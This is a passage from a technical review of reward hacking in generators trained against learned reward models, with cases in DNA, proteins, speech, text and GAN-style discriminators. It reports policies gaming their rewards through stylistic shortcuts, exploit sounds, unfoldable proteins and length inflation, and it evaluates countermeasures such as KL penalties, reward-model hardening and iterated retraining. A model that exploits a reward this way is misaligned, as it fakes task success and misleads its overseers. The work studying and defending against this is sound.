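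Sampling can find errors of this kind without the reward gradient. Tiwari and colleagues also trained policies on competition mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using only the scores from a process reward model. The policies earned rewards above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of their answers were correct. The researchers attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* likewise found that image generators trained by reinforcement learning consistently exploited a wide range of rewards, producing unrealistic images full of visual flaws. *GARDO* (2025) lists extreme colour saturation and visual noise among the typical exploits in image generation, where the usual training methods include both policy gradients and backpropagation. Severe reward hacking therefore does not require access to the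 reward gradient, although access could still make hacking faster or more likely.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the errors. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) traces both adversarial behaviour and reward hacking to sharp regions, where the score changes steeply. It proposes taking gradients from a flattened version of the reward, made by perturbing the reward model's inputs and parameters. This should work well against errors like the narrow ripple in the earlier example. But Tiwari and colleagues found wide regions of inflated scores in one of their reward models, and mild flattening would leave much of a wide region intact. The evidence for flattening comes mostly from proxy rewards, with only a limited human study.

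The reward model's gradient contains useful information as well as errors, since *∇-Reasoner* (2026) uses it to improve individual responses after training. The method adjusts the logits at each position in a response, using a straight-through estimator to carry the gradient back to them. Its objective also includes the response's probability under the language model, which discourages high-scoring text that no longer reads like natural language.

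### What limits the extra risk

The gradient for token j is (1/τ) w_j (v_j − Σ_i w_i v_i), so its size depends on w_j, the token's weight in the soft token. At τ = 1, a token with a weight of one in a million and a slope 5 above the average gets a gradient of only 0.000005, so backpropagation can't immediately make a very unlikely token common.

This protection is incomplete. Unlike REINFORCE, backpropagation can give a rare token a small push with every sample, even before the policy first picks it. The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny but consistent gradient can still produce a normal-sized step. In a language model, though, gradients from other tokens affect the same parameters and will often outweigh it. A steep enough slope can also make up for a small weight. If the slope were 5,000 above the average, the gradient in this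 example would be 0.005.

Backpropagation also helps little in finding exploits that earn no reward until several tokens are in place. The gradient measures how a small change to the current text affects the reward, and it may be zero or point the wrong way until most of the exploit is present. Backpropagation more easily finds exploits that earn reward gradually, but sampling finds those readily too.

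Lowering the Gumbel-Softmax temperature τ reduces the influence of mixtures. Once τ is small, the distortion from the extra terms shrinks roughly in proportion to it. At τ = 0.1, the mean gradient for C's logit is about 0.14 with the A–B term and 0.17 with the B–C term, both close to the correct 0.15. However, lowering τ also increases the gradient's variance. The simple straight-through estimator has no temperature to lower, so its bias remains.

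A KL penalty works with either family of methods because it depends on the policy's probabilities, not on how the trainer estimates the reward gradient. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that it slows reward growth in image generators too. But the penalty can't correct a misleading reward gradient. The distorted gradients in the table arise at the start of training, when the penalty's own gradient is zero.

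Finally, bias may sometimes protect the policy from the reward model's errors. Jang and colleagues point out that learning the temperature during training can act as entropy regularisation, which discourages a network from becoming too confident. In the three-token example, the simple straight-through estimator with the A–B term has the same mean as the exact gradient of

J + 4p_A p_B

The second term amounts to a bonus for splitting probability between A and B. Without a KL penalty, a policy that follows this mean gradient ends up choosing A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%, for a true reward of 0.625. The exact proxy gradient leads to a policy that always chooses C, with a true reward of 0.

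With the B–C term, the same estimator leads to a policy that chooses C 75% of the time and B 25%, and its true reward is also 0. A trainer who sees only the scores of real text can't tell these two reward models apart.

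## What happened when policies were trained by backpropagation through a reward model?

Researchers have used Gumbel-Softmax and reward gradients to train generators of DNA, proteins, speech and text. The reward model's score usually went up. Only some of the experiments measured the quality of the outputs in another way, and few trained a policy-gradient method on the same reward.

### DNA sequences

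An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that increases the activity of genes. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) trained a model to design enhancers that are highly active in a line of human liver cells. Their method, DRAKES, fine-tunes a masked diffusion model, which starts from 200 blanks and fills them in with the four DNA letters over 128 steps.

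DRAKES uses Gumbel-Softmax at each step and adds the straight-through estimator for the final sequence. Adding the estimator improved the results, and Wang, Uehara and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having been trained only on real sequences. DRAKES backpropagates through only the last 50 steps to save memory and make optimisation easier.

The training data were about 700,000 sequences whose activity other researchers had measured in the laboratory. Wang, Uehara and colleagues split them by chromosome and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward during policy training, and the other scored the finished sequences. A separate classifier predicted whether the DNA would be accessible inside the cell, as active enhancers should be.

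Two more measures checked whether the sequences looked natural. One is the correlation between the frequencies of three-letter strings in the designs and in the most active 0.1% of real sequences. The other is the approximate log-likelihood of the designs under the pretrained model. These are the main results:

| Method | Predicted activity | Accessible | Three-letter correlation | Log-likelihood |
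|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 | −261 |
| Classifier guidance | 3.30 | 0.0% | −0.07 | −266 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 4.15 | 39.9% | 0.84 | −259 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 | −264 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 | −281 |

Without the KL penalty, DRAKES reached a higher predicted activity, but fewer of its sequences were accessible and they looked much less natural. Their log-likelihood under the pretrained model was −281, slightly lower than the −277 (200 × log ¼) that any sequence would get from a model that picked each of the 200 letters at random.

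This is overoptimisation, but it is mild by the accessibility measure, since 82.5% is still far above the pretrained model's 1.5%. The accessibility classifier is also a neural network, and nobody tested the designs in cells.

The second reward model failed to detect the problem. It was trained without the half of the data used for the first, yet it still gave the less natural sequences a higher score. Wang, Uehara and colleagues explain that different chromosomes contain many similar regions, so the two halves were not very different. The two reward models also had the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, which makes shared errors more likely even when their training data are separate.

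### How the KL penalty helped

The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, too small for the change in objective alone to explain the whole difference in predicted activity. A policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most its average negative log-likelihood under that model. For the policy trained without the penalty, this average was about 281 nats, so its penalty would have been at most 0.28. The best possible policy under the penalised objective must score at least as well on that objective as this policy does, so its reward should be no more than 0.28 lower.

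The measured gap was 0.83. This comparison is rough because training used the first reward model and the gap was measured with the second. Still, it suggests that the penalty mainly changed or slowed the course of training and that the penalised run stopped well short of its optimum.

If so, stopping the unpenalised run earlier might have worked just as well, which is what Gao and colleagues found for policies trained with reinforcement learning. The results come from policies after 1,000 training steps, so they don't show whether stopping earlier would have worked here.

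The number of steps through which the gradient flowed back mattered about as much as the penalty:

| Steps of backpropagation | Predicted activity | Accessible | Three-letter correlation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.17 | 95.9% | 0.57 | −278 |
| 50 | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 | −264 |
| 75 | 4.61 | 52.8% | 0.24 | −268 |

Backpropagating through 75 steps gave the worst result on three of the four measures. Including more steps in principle gives a less biased gradient, because it counts more of the ways early choices affect the final sequence, but Wang, Uehara and colleagues say that gradients accumulate over a long path and make optimisation harder. They preferred 50 steps to 25, although 25 did better on activity and accessibility and worse only on naturalness.

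The temperature schedule made little difference. A constant temperature gave a predicted activity of 5.89 and an accessibility rate of 91.6%, close to the results in the first table, where the temperature fell during generation.

### Slopes and scores in the same experiment

Classifier guidance and sequential Monte Carlo leave the pretrained model unchanged and steer it while it generates a sequence. They make a useful comparison because classifier guidance relies on the reward model's gradients, while sequential Monte Carlo relies on its scores.

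Classifier guidance changes the probability of each possible letter according to how much that letter is expected to raise the reward. Like the straight-through estimator, it estimates the change in reward from the reward model's gradient at the current sequence. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many sequences in parallel, scores them during generation, and replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones.

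In the DNA experiment, classifier guidance raised the predicted activity from 0.17 to 3.30, but none of its sequences were accessible. Sequential Monte Carlo did better on both measures. On a protein task, guidance had almost no effect, while sequential Monte Carlo nearly doubled the share of successful designs. Wang, Uehara and colleagues note that the slope approximation has no theoretical guarantee for discrete sequences.

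This is some evidence that a reward model's gradients can be misleading where its scores are more useful. However, neither method trains a policy, and classifier guidance relies on a single approximate gradient at each step. DRAKES also uses gradients, and it beat both methods on activity and accessibility.

A gap between the proxy and other measures can also appear when a method uses only the reward model's scores. Sequential Monte Carlo reached three-quarters of DRAKES's predicted activity but less than half its accessibility rate. *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (2025), which uses the same DNA data, likewise reports that methods based on sequential Monte Carlo can produce sequences with fairly high predicted activity but poor accessibility.

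### Proteins that score well but don't fold

In the protein task, the model receives a three-dimensional backbone and must choose a sequence of amino acids that folds into that shape. The reward is the stability a network predicts for the sequence. A design counts as a success if a second reward model also predicts it will be stable and a separate program, ESMFold, predicts it will fold to within 2 ångströms of the intended shape.

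| Method | Predicted stable | Folds as intended | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 36.6% | 90.9% | 34.4% |
| Classifier guidance | 36.9% | 90.9% | 34.7% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 68.5% | 93.8% | 63.6% |
| DRAKES | 86.4% | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 100.0% | 34.1% | 34.1% |

Training without the penalty left the success rate about the same as before. The pretrained model's sequences usually folded correctly but were often unstable. After training without the penalty, the second reward model rated every sequence as stable, but only about a third folded into the right shape. The typical deviation from the intended shape rose from 0.85 to 7.3 ångströms. The sequences also became less varied.

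This is the clearest case of overoptimisation in these experiments. The reward model had learned to predict stability from variants of a few hundred proteins, and nothing in that training directly taught it to give a low score to a sequence that would fold into a different structure. Results were similar under a different measure of folding, ESMFold's confidence in its own prediction. The success rate was 72.3% with the penalty and 40.4% without it.

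The judge was more independent here than in the DNA experiment. It was trained on all the proteins, including the 12 test proteins, which were not in the first reward model's training data. Removing the KL penalty raised the median stability predicted by the reward model used in training from 0.70 to 0.83. The median predicted by the judge rose only from 1.095 to 1.108, about one-tenth as much.

Wang, Uehara and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge largely avoids the problem they saw with DNA. The judge did discount the extra proxy reward, but it scored the two sets of designs nearly equally even though most of one set failed to fold, a failure that only a measure of a different property revealed.

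### Policy gradients on the DNA task

Neither experiment trained a policy-gradient method, so they show that backpropagation can overoptimise but don't show that it does so more than policy gradients. Researchers have since applied policy gradients to the same pretrained DNA model, using the same reward models and measures. One method, which adapts PPO's clipping and GRPO's group advantages to discrete diffusion, reached a predicted activity of 7.55 and an accessibility rate of 99.5%. With additional correction steps during generation, these figures rose to 7.64 and 99.9%.

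Both are higher than DRAKES achieved with or without a KL penalty. If every method followed the same curve, a predicted activity above 6.44 should have come with an accessibility rate below 82.5%, so the policy-gradient method evidently found different sequences. Their three-letter correlation was worse, at 0.50, or 0.64 with the correction steps, compared with 0.89 for DRAKES.

These results don't show that sampling resists reward hacking better, because the comparison doesn't match the methods on KL. It gives log-likelihoods instead. The policy-gradient designs have a log-likelihood of about −244, higher than the pretrained model's own −261, but this isn't evidence that the policy stayed close to the reference model.

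For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 200 tosses is all heads, with a log-probability of −102, compared with about −135 for a typical sequence. A policy that always produced 200 heads would therefore score well on likelihood, but its KL divergence from the coin would be 102 nats. Similarly, DNA designs can have a high likelihood because they come from a narrow set of very probable sequences. Checking whether this happened would require the KL, or a measure of diversity alongside the likelihood.

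The comparison is also hard to interpret because the figures for DRAKES are the published ones, and its setting of 50 backpropagation steps was not the best for activity or accessibility.

Sampling-based training can also go wrong on this task. When researchers removed one component from another policy-gradient method, its predicted activity was still 6.62, but its accessibility rate was 67.3%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across three random seeds, so some runs must have done far worse than others.

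*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) plots accessibility, naturalness and diversity against predicted activity on the same task for DRAKES, the policy-gradient method DDPO, and its own method. Readers can therefore compare the methods at the same level of proxy reward, which a table of final results doesn't allow.

### Emotional speech

The speech experiments have the advantage of human judges. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied DiffRO, the Gumbel-Softmax method for speech models described earlier, to emotional speech. Its reward model recognises which emotion a recording expresses, and the policy gets a high reward if the reward model recognises the emotion that the prompt asked for.

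The paper proposing Robust Reward Policy Optimization (RRPO) reports that the policy learned to exploit the reward model by adding mouth clicks and harsh consonants. The reward model scored these sounds as emotional, but they made the speech sound worse. RRPO keeps the same training method but tries to prevent this with a reward model that is harder to exploit.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5. The test covered 50 utterances, ten for each of five emotions. Here are the average ratings with their 95% confidence intervals:

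| Method | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech model | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

DiffRO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on emotion and lower on naturalness, which is the pattern reward hacking would produce. But the ratings are weak evidence, because the difference in naturalness is 0.11 points and its margin of error is about 0.15 (√(0.07² + 0.13²)) if the two averages are independent. DiffRO's naturalness was also only 0.04 points lower than the original model's. The main evidence for reward hacking is therefore what the researchers heard in the recordings.

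By the same calculation, RRPO's lead over DiffRO is 0.20 ± 0.16 for naturalness and 0.13 ± 0.14 for emotion. The naturalness lead is probably real, but the emotion lead could be due to chance. RRPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning is clear for emotion but not for naturalness. Comparing each listener's ratings of the same text might give more precise estimates.

Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that DiffRO is especially vulnerable because a direct gradient amplifies any flaw in the reward model. Their experiment doesn't test this claim. They didn't compare DiffRO with a policy-gradient method or report how far any policy moved from the original model.

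### Three ways to harden a reward model

RRPO fine-tunes the reward model on 10,000 recordings that people labelled with an emotion. Three changes to this training are meant to make the model harder to exploit.

**Label smoothing** discourages overconfidence. The setting used here changes the target probabilities from 100% for the labelled emotion and 0% for the other four to 92% and 2%. Because the reward is the negative of the reward model's training loss, smoothing also changes the policy's objective. Raising the probability of the right emotion from 92% to 99% would increase the ordinary reward by 0.07, but it lowers the smoothed reward by 0.10. The policy therefore gains no reward from making an emotion more obvious once the reward model gives it a probability of 92%. Like the bounded rewards discussed earlier, this weakens the pressure toward extreme scores.

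**Energy-adaptive mixup** adds part of one recording to another at a random relative volume. The reward model learns to predict a blend of the two emotion labels, weighted by the length and loudness of the added part. If the added part has a weight of 0.2, its label accounts for 20% of the loss and the other recording's label for 80%. This trains the reward model on inputs between real examples, where its scores would otherwise be arbitrary. The aim is to make scores vary gradually, so that a tiny alteration to a recording can't change the predicted emotion.

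**Adversarial training** looks for the small change to the reward model's internal representation that would increase its loss the most, and then trains the model to give the right answer despite that change. If h is the representation and L the loss, the change is

δ = 0.5 × ∇L / ‖∇L‖

where the gradient is taken with respect to h. For small changes, the loss after adding δ is approximately L + 0.5‖∇L‖. RRPO gives this second loss a weight of 0.5, so the total is about

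1.5 L + 0.25 ‖∇L‖

The last term penalises steep slopes, which an ordinary reward-model loss does not limit. It applies to slopes inside the network and only indirectly to slopes with respect to the sound tokens.

To test the reward models separately from the policies, Wang, Gao and colleagues measured how accurately they recognised emotions in three other collections of recordings:

| Reward model | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Mandarin) | ESD (Mandarin) |
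|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRO | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| With label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| With mixup added | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| With adversarial training added | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

Mixup brought the largest gains on two of the three collections. Adversarial training helped on one and slightly reduced accuracy on the other two. Wang, Gao and colleagues treat accuracy on unfamiliar recordings as a sign of resistance to reward hacking, but the link is uncertain because a reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test set can still produce a worse policy, as the experiments with story-writing policies showed.

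Listeners rated only the complete method, so their ratings don't show which of the three changes mattered. Some of the improvement may come from the additional human-labelled recordings, since the table doesn't include a reward model fine-tuned on them in the ordinary way.

### Short texts with low toxicity

DRAKES also includes a small text experiment. The policy was a masked diffusion model with 130 million parameters that generated 20 tokens at a time, and the reward model gave less toxic text higher scores. After 100 training steps, the average score rose from 7.00 to 10.04. A version of sequential Monte Carlo guided by the reward gradient reached 9.82 without training.

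The same reward model was used to train the policy and to score the final texts. The result therefore shows that backpropagation can raise the proxy reward of a small text model, but not whether the texts remained readable or were actually less toxic.

### Positive film reviews

Nel compared backpropagation with policy gradients on an ordinary language model that writes one token at a time. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Nel trained only a small set of added weights. The policy had to continue the beginning of a film review in a positive tone, using up to 64 tokens. The reward model was a sentiment classifier trained on 5,000 reviews.

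The experiment compared the soft-token and straight-through versions of GRADE, Nel's method, with PPO and REINFORCE. All four methods trained for 250 steps with 16 responses per step:

| Method | Test reward | Spread of gradients | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE, soft tokens | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported | 1.5 hours |
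| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |

The straight-through version did best by a wide margin. This shows that backpropagating a reward gradient through 64 generated tokens can train a fairly large language model effectively on a single GPU.

The classifier that supplied the training reward also scored the policy's outputs on new test prompts, so the 0.763 is a proxy reward. A policy could get this score by writing convincing positive reviews or by repeating words of praise. Nel describes the task as a test of whether the model can change its tone while remaining fluent, but gives no measure of fluency and no ratings from people or another model.

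### How far the review policies moved

By the end of training, the straight-through policy had a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 nats from the original policy, while the REINFORCE policy had stayed near zero. At 11 nats, a typical response is about 60,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the original one. Because one policy changed a great deal and the other hardly changed, the comparison is only weak evidence of how the two estimators would compare at equal KL.

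Making reviews positive should not require such a large change. Suppose the original model writes positive continuations half the time. A policy that wrote only those, in the same proportions as before, would have a KL from the original of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Even if only one continuation in ten were positive, the KL would be 2.3 nats. Much of the straight-through policy's KL must therefore come from changes other than selecting positive reviews that the original model could already write.

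The straight-through policy also moved too far from the original model for the stated objective. All the methods used a KL coefficient of 0.1, so a KL of 10 to 12 gives a penalty of 1.0 to 1.2. If the reward is the classifier's probability of a positive review, as the figures suggest, it can't exceed 1. Subtracting the penalty from the test reward gives the straight-through policy a total between −0.24 and −0.44, compared with about 0.6 for REINFORCE. REINFORCE would then be better on the objective that both methods were supposed to maximise. The original model would also beat the straight-through policy, because it has no penalty and its reward is at least zero. This assumes that the reported KL is the same quantity as the one in the loss.

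REINFORCE's low KL suggests that its reward of 0.617 may be close to the untrained model's. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to 0.07 at a KL of 0.01 and 0.22 at a KL of 0.1. The results table doesn't include the untrained model, so we can't tell how much any method improved on it.

### The policy-gradient baselines

The settings may have disadvantaged the policy-gradient methods. Nel's REINFORCE used a moving average of past rewards as its baseline, which doesn't adjust for differences between prompts. The experiment left out RLOO and GRPO, although Nel discusses both as simpler alternatives to PPO.

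PPO used a discount of 0.99 and a GAE parameter λ of 0.95. The final reward's direct weight in a token's advantage is therefore multiplied by 0.99 × 0.95 for each later token, which leaves only about 2% for the first of 64 tokens. The rest of the learning signal comes from the value network's predictions, which may be poor after so few training steps. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, PPO worked best with λ = 1, which avoids this problem.

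Nel reports significance tests that favour the straight-through version, but the tests compare rewards from the last fifth of the training steps. Those steps come from the same runs and are not independent, so the tests don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

The claim about generalisation has a similar weakness. The straight-through policy scored 0.077 higher on the test set than on the validation set, which Nel interprets as a sign that it generalises well. But validation took place every 100 steps, and the test came at the end of training, after 250 steps. The policy was still improving, so the extra training before the test could explain the higher score.

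### Why the soft-token version failed

The soft-token version, the purer form of Gumbel-Softmax, produced gradients with more than 1,000 times the spread of REINFORCE's, and their norm sometimes exceeded 200. This conflicts with the paper's proposition that Gumbel-Softmax never has more variance than REINFORCE. The one-token calculations had already shown that proposition to be false in general.

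Nel calls these figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. The figures also depend on the size of the gradients. Dividing every reward by 10 would make the gradients' standard deviation ten times smaller without making the estimate any more informative. The straight-through version's low figure of 0.003 therefore doesn't show that its gradients were more accurate than REINFORCE's. Showing that would require comparing each method's spread with the size of its average gradient, at the same policy.

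The temperature stayed high because training stopped after 250 steps. Nel's schedule lowers it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, so it had reached only about 1.82. At this temperature, even a confident choice turns into a broad mixture. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 90% and each of 100 others 0.1%. Without noise, the softmax at a temperature of 1.8 gives the likely token only 30% of the weight, and the other 100 tokens share the remaining 70%. The policy then has to continue a text made of such mixtures, which are very different from anything in its training data.

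The straight-through version uses these mixtures only in its backward pass, which probably explains much of the difference between the two versions. Nel also attributes the poor results to the mismatch between soft and real tokens.

During training, the soft-token version's reward stayed near 0.35, but its ordinary sampled text earned 0.590 on the test set. The reward model's scores for soft tokens were therefore a poor guide to its scores for real text, and in this case were too low.

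## What changes when the reward model is retrained along with the policy?

RRPO, the speech method, hardened its reward model once and then left it fixed. Other methods keep updating the reward model while the policy trains, so that an exploit stops earning reward soon after the policy adopts it. The reward that the policy is trained to maximize then keeps changing, and each update can expose a different error.

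### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

A reward model's accuracy depends on which responses it has to compare. In the three-token example, only the pairs A with B and A with C have a better and a worse token. The flawed reward model ranks A and B correctly but A and C wrongly. Under the initial policy, B is six times as common as C, so the reward model ranks about 86% of these pairs correctly. After training with β = 0.5, the policy chooses B 7% of the time and C 66% of the time. The reward model's scores haven't changed, but it now ranks only about 10% of these pairs correctly.

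*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels on pairs from the initial policy may not solve this. Reward-model training minimizes the average loss on those pairs. A network that can't fit every comparison will fit the common ones best, and different comparisons become common as the policy changes. The estimated gradient of the true reward then stays wrong even with unlimited labels and samples. A network able to represent the judges' preferences exactly would avoid this error, but only if it also had enough data on rare responses.

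The shift can be visible inside the reward model, where Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses are outliers. As a warning signal, they report the share of responses so unusual that the starting policy would produce one as unusual less than 1% of the time. A rising share is a reason to stop training, and it could also indicate when to collect new labels.

### Relabelling token C

Suppose that judges compare C with the other tokens and the retrained reward model gives C the correct score of 0. At the initial policy, the exact gradient for C's logit changes from 0.15 to −0.03. At the policy that chooses C 66% of the time, the gradient is −0.18, so training quickly lowers C's probability.

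Now add a fourth token, D, which the initial policy chooses once in 100,000 times. D is worthless, but the reward model scores it 2, as it did C. The table gives the best policy at β = 0.1 after each correction, always measuring KL from the initial policy:

| Reward model | A | C | D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Overrates C and D | 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.00 |
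| Overrates only D | 58% | 0.001% | 42% | 0.58 |
| Correct | 99.99% | 0.002% | almost 0 | 1.00 |

While the reward model overrates both tokens, the policy chooses C so often that D rarely appears. A round of 1,000 comparisons uses 2,000 responses, and there is only an 18% chance that at least one of them contains D. Once C stops earning reward, D becomes the best remaining exploit and appears in about 850 of the next 2,000 responses. A second round of labels then removes that exploit too.

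This sequence ends well because there are only two errors and each correction is permanent. With a language model, nobody knows how many errors remain, and retraining on new comparisons can bring back an old one.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the desired endpoint as a stable reward model, one that would stay the same if the trainer optimised a policy against it and retrained it on the results. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point if the policy's outputs change only gradually when the reward model changes. Policy optimisation can violate this condition, because a tiny correction to the reward model can produce a very different policy. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and β = 0.002. The best policy chooses the first response 99.3% of the time if it scores 0.01 higher than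 the second, but only 0.7% of the time if it scores 0.01 lower.

### The first large test: adversarial networks for text

Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers tried to generate text with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator writes text, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a text came from a person. The generator's reward rises with that estimate, so the discriminator is a learned reward model that is constantly retrained.

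A perfectly trained discriminator gives a token the score q/(q + p), where q is its frequency in human text and p its frequency in the generator's. Suppose people write A, B and C 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, and the generator writes them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The scores are 0.375, 0.6 and 0.5. The generator gets the highest reward by writing only B, so if the discriminator stays fixed for too long, the generator's output loses all diversity. Retraining then lowers B's score to 0.375 and raises the scores of A and C to nearly 1, and the generator shifts back to them. The two networks can settle only if they take small enough steps to reach the point where p equals q.

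SeqGAN (2017) treated each word as a decision and trained the generator with REINFORCE. Its stability depended strongly on how many updates the generator and discriminator each received in turn. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016) used Gumbel-Softmax instead, but only to generate short arithmetic expressions, which is too small a test to show much about diversity in ordinary text. RelGAN (2019) applied Gumbel-Softmax to real sentences and used the temperature to trade diversity against quality. These systems also differed in their networks and tasks, so their results don't isolate the effect of the gradient estimator.

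Caccia and colleagues (2018) questioned whether adversarial training helped. Lowering a generator's sampling temperature makes its text better but more repetitive, so a generator can score higher on quality alone by producing less varied text. When they measured quality and diversity together, ordinary likelihood training, which teaches a network to predict human text, did better than the GANs. Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019), in *Judge the Judges*, cite this and two other studies as evidence that likelihood training was at least as good.

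In their own experiment, 900 people tried to separate real product reviews from those written by 12 generators, including SeqGAN and two other GANs, with five people judging each review. Seven automated discriminators did the same task. The human judgements did not correlate well with the automated ones, which casts doubt on fooling a discriminator as a goal, even if the discriminator is retrained to track every change in the policy.

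### Discriminators for current language models

More recent work applies this idea to much stronger generators. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation, in which a student model learns from the text of a teacher whose internals it can't access, while a discriminator tries to tell the two models' responses apart. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat responses.

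*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports the most direct test of retraining. Its discriminator, PARED, distinguishes the policy's responses from 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, so it requires no preference comparisons. It uses only eight response features, such as length and a language model's rating of helpfulness, so researchers can inspect what the reward model has learned.

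They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, starting from a version already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Another language model then compared its responses with those of the original Qwen model:

| Discriminator | With the length feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Retrained during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

The fine-tuned policy had a win rate of 79.0% before it was trained against the frozen discriminator, which made it much worse. The discriminator had learned to reward length, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, demonstrations outscored the policy's responses less than 8% of the time. When the discriminator was retrained along with the policy, responses stayed near 648 tokens.

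Removing the length feature protected the policy almost as well as retraining did, but removing a feature works only when the trainer already knows which one the policy will exploit. The confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs, and the judge may have favoured a particular style.

Retraining the reward model can make training unstable. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a model to accompany a musician, updates its discriminator only when the policy is doing well against it. The threshold is an average adversarial reward of 1, which a piece receives if the discriminator assigns it a 63% probability of being real.

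*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the discriminator's reward also depends on which of the student's responses it is trained against, and keeps some comparisons throughout training for stability. A discriminator trained only on recent responses may stop giving low scores to behaviour that the student no longer produces.

### Repeated rounds of human feedback

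The simplest way to update an ordinary reward model is to collect new preferences. Developers have done this in repeated rounds since at least 2022, but they rarely publish controlled comparisons. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm instructions, using a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each round, the policy answered each of 1,000 instructions twice, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

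After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model still had a positive gold score at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 was less effective but still far better than stopping after one round, so fresh outputs help even when the number of training comparisons stays the same. Some of the extra benefit of keeping everything may come from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Wolf and colleagues did not test this with 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy.

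Combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores or their weights, helped little with the smaller reward model. With the larger one, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round, but both methods require running every earlier reward model during policy training.

The trainer must also decide where the policy starts in each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better than continuing, but it didn't fix the worst runs.

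The four-token example suggests why. After training at β = 0.1 against the original reward model, the policy chooses C 99.98% of the time. When C's score is then corrected to 0, the exact gradient on its logit is only −0.0003, a hundredth of the gradient at the initial policy. About 94% of batches of 256 responses would contain only C. Every advantage in those batches is zero, so the corrected rewards produce no update in REINFORCE with the batch average as its baseline. Wolf and colleagues likewise blame the loss of randomness in policies they had trained for too long.

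No people labelled data in this study. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 processor, and scoring the results took another 18. Human judges would have to make 4,000 comparisons for the same design, and policy training would have to pause for each new set.

### Reusing the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues avoid the labelling cost by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. If y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, the weight is

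( π_now(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) × ( π_now(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) )

where π_ref is the policy that produced the comparisons. In the three-token example, when C's probability has reached 66%, a comparison of A with C counts about 55 times as much as one of A with B. If judges had labelled such pairs correctly but the reward model had failed to fit them, the weights would push it to correct the mistake. They can't help with errors in the labels or with responses that appear in none of the comparisons.

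In the experiments, PPO trained the policy against the current reward model, and the trainer refitted the reward model after every 100,000 responses. Each refit also came with a reference reset. The largest policy used GRPO instead. These are the win rates against reference responses, according to the gold reward model that had labelled the comparisons:

| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | Reweighted, three stages |
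|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
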